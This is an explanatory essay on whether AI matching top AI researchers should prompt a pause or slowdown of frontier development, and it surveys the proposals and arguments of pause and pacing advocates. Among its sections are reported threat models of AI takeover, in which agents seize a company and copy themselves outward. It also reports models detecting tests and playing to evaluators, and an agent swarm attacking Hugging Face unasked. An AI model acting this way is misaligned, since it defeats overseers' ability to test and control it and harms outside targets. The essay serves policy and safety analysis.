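# Would AI that matches the best AI researchers force a decision to delay frontier development?

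## What it would mean for AI to match the best AI researchers

Research parity is the point at which AI systems are as good as the best human AI researchers at every part of AI research. Several people who build or follow these systems expect it soon. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted in 2025 that one was a few years off. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI this capable was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months.

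These forecasts matter because a company whose AI systems could do AI research could use them to build better ones. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, might then improve faster than anyone could test them or write rules for them. Some researchers and politicians conclude that developers should stop or slow down before that happens, or when it does. Others think a delay would achieve nothing or make matters worse.

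### What AI researchers do

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust during a long training process until the model performs well at the tasks its developers care about. AI researchers look for ways to change this process to make models more capable or safer. Chan and colleagues divide this research into four stages. First, researchers propose ideas and decide which to try. Second, they design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and gathering data. Third, they run the experiments, sometimes across many machines, and watch for signs of failure. Fourth, they analyse the results and use them to come up with new ideas.

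No company has enough computing power, or compute, to try everything, so a researcher who picks better experiments makes more progress with the same machines. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls this skill research taste, which covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It predicts that research taste will matter more as AI takes over the coding, because a project that can write any experiment in minutes still has to wait for chips to run it.

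Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, illustrates the difference between execution and judgement with an ordinary career at the company. A new engineer gets a specific job, such as repairing an export button. Later the same engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide which problems deserve a team. Anthropic judged at the time that its model Claude could match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but fell well short of them in choosing goals.

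Research parity means that AI matches the best researchers across all the work of a career. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, breaks the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks, including catching problems during a training run, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and deciding whether a training recipe deserves a bigger trial. It rates each task from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a human leads; at 4, AI completes most of it from a general request while a human supervises; at 5, AI needs little or no human involvement. At research parity, AI could reach a 5 on practically every task, even if a company chose to keep people supervising. Most coding tests cover a small part of this work. Training a small model to do something new falls far short of running five projects at once, over a million lines of code, with no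 clear criterion of success.

The list is only a guide. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, and Epoch AI allows that they might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. It is better to define parity by the results AI systems achieve than by which human research tasks they can do.

There is also a dispute about how much of the job depends on taste. Anthropic points out that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current frontier models, come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Patel makes a related argument that mathematicians care about many conjectures mainly for the theories they might inspire, whereas an AI company wants recipes that train better models and doesn't need the theory. Skill at well-scoped problems would then be worth more in AI research than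 in mathematics. If Patel is right, research could speed up a great deal before parity. Epoch AI likewise allows that an intelligence explosion, a period in which automated research makes progress faster and faster, could begin before full automation. That would weaken the case for treating parity as the point when a decision about delay has to be made, but AI would still have to choose problems well to reach parity, because the best researchers do.

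### Milestones close to parity

Writers on the subject often treat four milestones as one, though they could arrive years apart. The most modest is automated coding. The AI Futures Project defines an "Automated Coder" as a system that could replace a project's entire coding staff. It places this before the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which also has the taste of the top human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete. The second system is the nearest equivalent to research parity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He writes that the pieces are already in place to automate the engineering of today's systems, but that automating the creative part depends on current trends continuing.

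Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems improving the next generation of AI systems. People use the term for very different degrees of automation. OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of RSI in its current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), while many observers replied that coding agents directed by humans are far from real RSI. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. "Full" RSI is the clearer name for that case, in which AI systems do the work without human direction or understanding.

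Parity is a level of ability and full RSI is a way of working, so either could come without the other. A company with systems at parity could still have people set the research directions and check the results, and accept that human review would slow the work. A company could also let a mediocre system train its successor unaided. Clark expects something like this within a year or two, as a proof of concept with models behind the frontier, and told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 was above 60%. Such an event would count as self-improvement but might be little evidence of whether AI had matched the best researchers.

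Superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best human experts in every field, is a much stronger claim than parity with the best AI researchers. Parity concerns one occupation, so a system could be excellent at training models without being especially good at surgery or diplomacy. Patel expects parity first and then, by 2030, AI at least as good as the best experts in every field, and calls that second stage superintelligence. The AI Futures Project uses a stricter definition, under which superintelligence must outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional.

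A laboratory would also care about a system's speed and cost. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* includes both in its milestone for AI that dominates top experts in virtually all cognitive work, which requires the system to be at least twice as fast as the experts and within a factor of five on cost. Parity alone sets no condition on either. One slow, expensive system at parity would be like one more excellent colleague, while thousands of cheap copies working around the clock would amount to a different sort of institution. Chan and colleagues think that many copies are possible if there is enough compute to run them.

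### From Good's argument to the case for delay

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines might design better machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

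Retellings tend to drop that proviso, as an article in Gizmodo observes, along with the paper's opening sentence. Good did not advocate delay, and wrote in that sentence that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The present debate also needs a weaker premise than Good's. A machine has to be good at designing machines to start the process, but it does not have to surpass people at everything, so attention has shifted from superintelligence to research parity. Good's "unquestionably" now looks too strong, because better designs may become harder to find and compute may run short.

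The argument that parity calls for a delay builds on Good's in five steps:

1. AI systems reach research parity, and soon. The test is how close present systems are to the best human researchers.
2. Parity greatly speeds up research. This depends on how much AI already speeds up the work, and on whether automated research would keep accelerating.
3. Capabilities outrun safety work, the research and checking that keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Whether extra time would make AI safer is partly a question about this gap.
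4. A delay would help to close the gap. Here it matters what people could do with the time, and how much time each kind of delay would gain.
5. Someone is able to impose the delay. The candidates are companies, acting under their own safety policies, and governments that might make rival developers slow down together.

The third step doesn't follow automatically from the second, because automated researchers could work on safety too. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may still lag because it is harder to measure. A company can tell more easily whether a change makes a model better at programming than whether it makes the model more honest, particularly if the model may be hiding misbehaviour. They also describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much people need to understand and control the research and how much they actually do. Automation could widen this gap by producing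 more experiments and code than anyone can review, or narrow it by freeing researchers to do the reviewing and leaving detailed logs of everything the AI did. Their paper leaves open which effect would be larger.

People disagree with different steps of the argument. Anthropic accepts much of it and thinks more time would probably be good, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development. Patel replied, "Pause to do what?", as quoted in the headline of Tech Times' *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Someone who believes that parity is months away could still raise this objection to the fourth step.

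### Three senses of "force"

Parity might force a decision in the sense of giving people a strong moral reason to make one. This claim needs less than the full argument, since someone who doubts that a delay would work may still think that those in charge should choose a course deliberately. In Patel's November 2026 debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. They agreed that a workable plan was needed at either probability. That seems right, since few people would want to face a one-in-five chance of such an event without a plan.

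Political or commercial pressure can push people into a decision whether or not they have good reasons for it. Sanders's demand is one example. Competition mostly pushes against delay because, as Anthropic notes, a developer that continues while others pause could take the lead. Chan and colleagues worry that pressure from rapid progress could drive officials into hasty restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable.

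A written rule can force a decision too. Some company safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability or acceleration that trigger extra measures, and a law could do the same. The required measure might be tighter security or a written case that the model is safe, rather than a delay. Such a rule is useless unless someone measures the ability or acceleration it refers to. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

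In practice, any of these can occur without the others. A company might cross a threshold in its own policy while no politician is paying attention, and voters might demand a halt years before AI matches the best researchers. People can also indefinitely ignore a moral reason to delay.

Continuing development is also a choice. People at each company approve the next training run and decide when a new model may start working on the company's own code. A company that never discusses delay still makes these decisions, and is as responsible for them as it would be for a pause.

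### Kinds of delay

A pause is a halt to the development of more capable models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). The letter did not call for a pause on all AI research or on products already in use, as the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, proposed a narrower halt in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). He argued that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Anthropic thinks any credible pause needs a condition for ending it, as Christiano's has, along with an agreed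 trigger and someone to adjudicate.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, for instance by capping the compute a company may use for research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for developers to "pace the frontier", and the blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, takes that phrase to cover pauses as well as slowdowns. The narrower meaning is more useful because a developer that slows down still ends up with a stronger model, unlike one that pauses.

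A company can also finish a model and delay its use. Delaying public release keeps the model from customers, including any who are criminals, but staff may still use it. Internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, often starts before release. For example, Anthropic's record of its own code output marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. Delaying release therefore need not slow research, whereas delaying internal deployment affects research directly. The simplest way to delay internal deployment is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which nobody may use the new model to improve later ones.

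## The case for stopping frontier development

Most people who want to halt frontier development want to do so before AI matches the best AI researchers. They doubt that people could control the systems that would follow, or take power back from them, and they think clear evidence of the danger may arrive too late to act on.

### What the proposals would halt

Eli Lifland (2026) described the AI Futures Project's three-stage plan in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if that attempt failed and the Chinese government seemed set on racing to superintelligence. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China,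 while looking for ways to slow China down.

The aim of stopping is to prevent anyone from building an AI that threatens human survival until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Lifland thinks this will take many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a halt by the United States alone could not provide enough time. Amodei, who favours pacing, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

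The first stage of the plan uses up the lead that the last stage depends on. While American developers pause, Chinese developers can catch up, which leaves the Americans less able to go slowly afterwards. The negotiators would therefore need to reach a deal, or give up on one, while some of the lead remained.

Christiano's narrower halt would stop work on improving algorithms until companies can prevent theft. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. If the companies later stopped for safety reasons, an adversary with stolen models or methods could race ahead. Christiano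 thinks fixing the companies' security would take months, possibly six to twelve.

Christiano asked for something broader that same month in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. He described a slowdown as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models", as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. The two requests differ because a company could stop training bigger models and still improve its algorithms, or do the reverse. His reason for both is that developers should slow down now until they have the means to slow down later.

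Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit, covered in Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026), he said he would exempt voice models and specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while their staff made those models more reliable and secure and helped to patch critical infrastructure. He used to favour narrow technical rules but said that the companies had blocked them for years.

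### Whether parity is the last chance to steer

Advocates of stopping care about parity with the best researchers because they think AI will quickly move past it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If AI improved as quickly at AI research, human researchers would soon be unable to follow and correct what the AI systems were doing.

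Christiano has described AI going from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" ability in a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that people urgently need to know whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. Kokotajlo told Patel that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He expects people to lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

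Go is weak evidence for the speed of this change. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won each one, whereas an AI research experiment may occupy expensive machines for weeks and give an ambiguous result. The fast scenario also requires AI systems to keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of compute, through many rounds of improvement. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is not enough evidence for that. If he is right, AI could stay near parity for years, and people could still change course.

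The case for stopping can hold even if a rapid loss of control is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at only one in ten may still want to stop if the loss would be permanent.

### Whether the damage would be permanent

Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth. In the lecture that Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, Christiano said that Donald Trump would then be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if they did not, humans would no longer govern themselves.

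The mathematician Olle Häggström summarised Christiano's scenario in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026). In it, a large group of AI agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside machines. Billions of copies with superhuman abilities take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. Christiano added in his lectures that such a system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was attacking or the government was abusing its power.

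This would require agents that are both able to take over and inclined to try. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a better method during the intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that present ones mostly seem nice. Good behaviour in current models is some evidence against the scenario, but those models have never been in a position to take over.

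Christiano gave several probabilities, which are easy to confuse because they cover different periods and conditions.

| Event | Christiano's estimate | Period | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | nearer 10% than 1% | one year | none stated | Patel |
| AI takeover | significantly more than 10% | one year | developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them much | Patel |
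| Superintelligence | about one in three | one year | nobody slows the current trajectory | Patel |
| AI takeover | "something like a coin flip" | three years | development continues as fast as possible | Wells |

These are personal judgements, and other informed people make very different ones. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), though he said the figure was not precise. The blogger Nicholas Decker argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) that there is no realistic path to that outcome for at least three years. Still, the case for stopping does not depend on accepting Christiano's numbers. Even a tenth of his one-year figure would be a 1% annual chance of a permanent catastrophe,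 far more than regulators tolerate from a nuclear power station.

A halt might also become permanent. A forum post by wolajacy (2026), *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, attributes much of the recent progress to a surge of investment. It argues that a pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", after which the money might be hard to raise again. The post treats never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

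In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a halt is very unlikely to last forever, because people would not forget about something so valuable. She compares fear of a permanent halt to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. Her argument seems the better one, since even in wolajacy's account chips would keep improving, so a later generation could restart more cheaply. A long delay would still have serious drawbacks, but people could end it if they came to regret it, which might not be true of a takeover.

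### Whether a warning would come in time

Christiano doubts that developers who waited for signs of danger before stopping would see them. He said in Toronto that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want. A dangerous model might therefore pass its tests. He also thinks that companies' methods of assessing risk are probably too immature to reveal problems. Even if developers did find out, he says that "our brakes are not good enough" and that they might be unable to slow down fast enough.

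Irving has a different reason for not waiting. Experts still disagree about several of the most basic questions in AI safety, and Irving expects this to continue until it is too late to change course. If so, a government that waited for a consensus would not act in time. This reasoning could justify halting almost any technology whose dangers are disputed, but it is stronger for AI because many of the people who build AI think it could kill everyone.

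Häggström argues that merely slowing frontier development is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had earlier likened Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. After Anthropic promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training, Häggström decided that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison.

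Häggström calculates that if Anthropic is six model generations away from losing the ability to stop, and nothing else advances during the waiting periods, six 14-day delays would add up to 84 days, less than three months. He considers both assumptions generous. Amodei also wants the law to require longer waiting periods, but Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt them unless its competitors do.

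The fog comparison is a good argument against slowing down only a little, but it doesn't quite show that the driver has to stop. A driver can safely creep forward if the car can halt within the distance the driver can see. Similarly, AI developers could proceed slowly if they could detect a danger and stop before the next model made it worse. If Christiano is right about tests and brakes, they can't do that at their present speed, and a two-week wait would barely help. Better tests and security might eventually make slow progress safe. That possibility supports a halt until certain conditions are met more than it supports a halt with no conditions for ending it.

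### Whether anyone could carry out a halt

On the DealBook panel, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The strength of this objection depends on what the ban covers. The biggest training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and Hendrycks would leave most other uses of AI alone. Research on better algorithms is much harder to police, since a few people can do some of it with modest computing power. Hodak's objection therefore applies more to a compulsory version of Christiano's proposal than to Hendrycks's. A halt on large runs alone would also become less effective over time, as better algorithms let developers do more with smaller runs.

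A company could stop without waiting for a law, a proposal known in the recent debate as SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Häggström supports it on moral grounds. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on those who keep building. He is responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but opposes campaigning mainly for companies to stop alone.

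Decker, like Anthropic, worries that a pause by the leading companies would let others catch up. A company with a comfortable lead can spend money on monitoring, or delay when something looks risky, and Decker expects companies without that lead to take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.

The answer in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) is a limited pause. One leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves staff to safety research and products. If its rivals do not follow, it resumes training. This would limit how much of its lead the company could lose. But the company would still have to decide when its rivals had failed to follow, and they would have an incentive to keep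 it uncertain about whether they would pause.

Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, though he admits that few people share his view. A pause by those two companies would not stop development in China. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the fallback if negotiations with China failed would be to continue development slowly.

### Pausing now or later

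Some people object only to the timing. Patel subtitled the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." The quote is unattributed but probably Erdil's, because one part of the episode has the heading "Why Ege thinks it's too early to pause."

The worry about pausing too early is reasonable, because a pause needs public support to last, and voters who see no danger may soon want it to end. The next call for a pause might then meet more resistance, when the danger is greater. Safety researchers might also learn more from a later pause, because they could study models closer to the dangerous ones. Hendrycks thinks public support already exists, since the November midterm elections showed how strongly American voters feel about AI and politicians in Washington now discuss a pause openly. But voters can feel strongly about AI without worrying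 about an AI takeover, and a pause they supported for other reasons might end before anyone had made superintelligence safe.

In reply, Christiano says one of the outcomes he fears most is that the United States decides further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the important technology. American leaders would then have to either continue development they believed was dangerous or stop while another country continued. Each improvement that a poorly protected company makes before then gives a thief more to steal. Waiting for the public to understand the danger could therefore make a later pause much harder.

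This argument supports a short pause to improve security better than it supports stopping for many years. If Erdil is right that an intelligence explosion is unlikely in the next three years, a long halt now could use up public patience and delay useful technology well before the greatest danger. Pausing for six to twelve months to work on security would also have drawbacks, but the companies would still need that security whenever AI matched the best researchers.

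## The case for slowing development without stopping it

Supporters of pacing want developers to keep building better models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Many of them work at the companies that set the current pace, and a few run those companies. Like people who want a halt, they fear that automated research could get out of control, but they think a halt would have too many downsides or would never happen. Noah Smith wrote in *should we pace ai self improvement*, an August 2026 Noahpinion post, that the biggest question in the debate was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

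### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people had signed by September. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need. They are not yet asking anyone to slow down. They fear that automated research could advance faster than people's ability to control the results, and that people might then want more time but have no way to get it.

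Even someone as doubtful about an intelligence explosion as Erdil could sign this, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that employees want a slowdown now.

The signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause because China won't (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). All the competitors might accept a slower pace if each could be sure that the others would keep to it. They would need a way to check, which is presumably why the employees ask for tools and not just promises.

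The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* express rather different aims in their personal comments. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary, and wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Sutskever thinks pacing works only if it is international, and warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI says little about mechanisms but warns that the leading companies are very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that society might not be ready.

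Companies could act on Schulman's suggestion immediately. But if Sutskever is right, a scheme among American companies would not be enough, and governments would have to do the hardest part first.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei did not favour slowing down in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful ones. In June 2026 his complaint was still mainly about politics. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI that month, but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* said the company gave few specifics.

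By September, Amodei (2026) wanted developers to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

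Each reason makes the other more worrying. Badly behaved agents are manageable if they become more capable slowly, because developers have time to correct them, and rapid progress would be less alarming if developers could rely on how their agents behave. However, the evidence for the acceleration comes largely from the companies' own descriptions of their research, whereas the attack happened to an outside company.

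Amodei proposed a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access close to that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because the law makes some of this coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

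The first step is the least dramatic, but the others depend on it. Evaluators inside each company could tell rivals whether that company was keeping its promises. This would ease the fear that makes companies unwilling to slow down. Amodei does not insist on taking the steps in order and admits that some may be much harder than others.

### Why he rejects a pause

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that companies keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, with outsiders confirming that they have. Progress would still seem fast. He gives three reasons for not stopping entirely: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

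The worry about authoritarian states is a good reason not to stop alone for years. But a slowdown also uses up some of the American lead, so the worry matters more for deciding how much to slow down than for choosing between pausing and pacing. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei as answering that the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports export controls for this purpose.

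The benefits of AI matter a great deal to him. He thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to many deaths. Slowing development would also delay cures, though by less than a long halt would. This argument is weaker against a proposal like Hendrycks's, which would exempt specialised scientific models.

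Amodei's position rests mostly on his belief that safety is achievable. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. If he is right, a careful developer can get most of the benefits of AI at a small risk, and a halt would give up those benefits for little extra safety.

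Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is also less confident than Amodei. He wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning to make it reliably do what people want, and was not clearly on track to get one. According to Curi and colleagues, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

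A supporter of pacing can reply that nobody will find the plan without better models to study. Amodei compares research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This seems the best argument for pacing over a pause, because a pause would limit researchers to the models they already have. The argument holds only while each new model is weak enough for people to control if something goes wrong, because building a stronger one would create the danger that developers were trying to learn about.

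### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei moved from a plan for companies to an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs employee, describes what most of the five principles would require:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as the models they sell.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
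3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders check from inside the company that its safety practices work as described.
4. **A speed limit.** The law prevents full RSI. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a first, voluntary version, which could grow over time according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).
5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency blocks any model that reaches a capability threshold without safety and security to match.

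Amodei had also considered a compute cap in September. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap just slows the company down. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants people to be able to sue companies for the harm they cause even if those companies comply with the law.

Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. They also bring Amodei closer to the people who want a halt than his remarks about pausing suggest. If no company could show that its next model was safe enough, the agency would have to block them all, which would create a pause. The remaining disagreement is whether to let development continue until a model fails to meet the standard, as Amodei would, or to stop it until somebody shows that they can meet one, as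 advocates of a halt would.

### OpenAI's position

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's first detailed warning of the autumn, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), on September 6, six days before Amodei's essay. He expects the present speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement and says the moment "calls for extreme caution". Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, quotes the passage at length. OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but Pachocki thinks broader interventions are also necessary.

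He also wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", as Curi and colleagues reported. That wording allows for continuing at maximum speed for a while. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had built its "automated research intern". It also reported that its AI agents were working 3.1 workdays for each human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

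Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*), which did not commit him to any specific action. In a longer reply, Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. He warned against letting a few organisations hold all the power over AI and said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

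On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's position more fully in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes their two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes, who writes about education and technology, reads this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

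That is a little harsh, since the second principle closely resembles Amodei's fifth. But OpenAI doesn't propose an enforcer. Parekh notes that the essay includes no role for government and no waiting period. A company that judges its own safeguards would face the same competitive pressure that the employees described in July, and would be most tempted to pass itself when a rival was about to overtake it. However, OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, so it can evidently stop for a time without a law.

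### Why someone in a hurry might want to slow down

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that a slowdown could serve people who want the benefits of AI as soon as possible, though they usually oppose one. Rao sums up the idea in the subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI," which adapts a military saying that people who rush make mistakes and finish later.

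OpenAI's recent experience fits the saying. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused parts of its frontier development. More careful preparation might have avoided that delay. A much worse accident could lead a frightened government to ban large training runs. An impatient person should therefore accept any precaution that causes less delay than the accidents it prevents would. This argument supports modest delays better than long ones, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks serious accidents are unlikely.

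The slower pace might not feel slow. The blogger Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of the employees' statement want AI to go fast, but the pace they imagine is "not all that fast". Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could want to slow it greatly and still expect more progress than an opponent who doubts one is coming.

### Warning about the race while running in it

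Anthropic and OpenAI are producing the acceleration that their leaders call dangerous. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Mowshowitz also quotes Pachocki as writing that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but prioritizes recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research. Curi and colleagues reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

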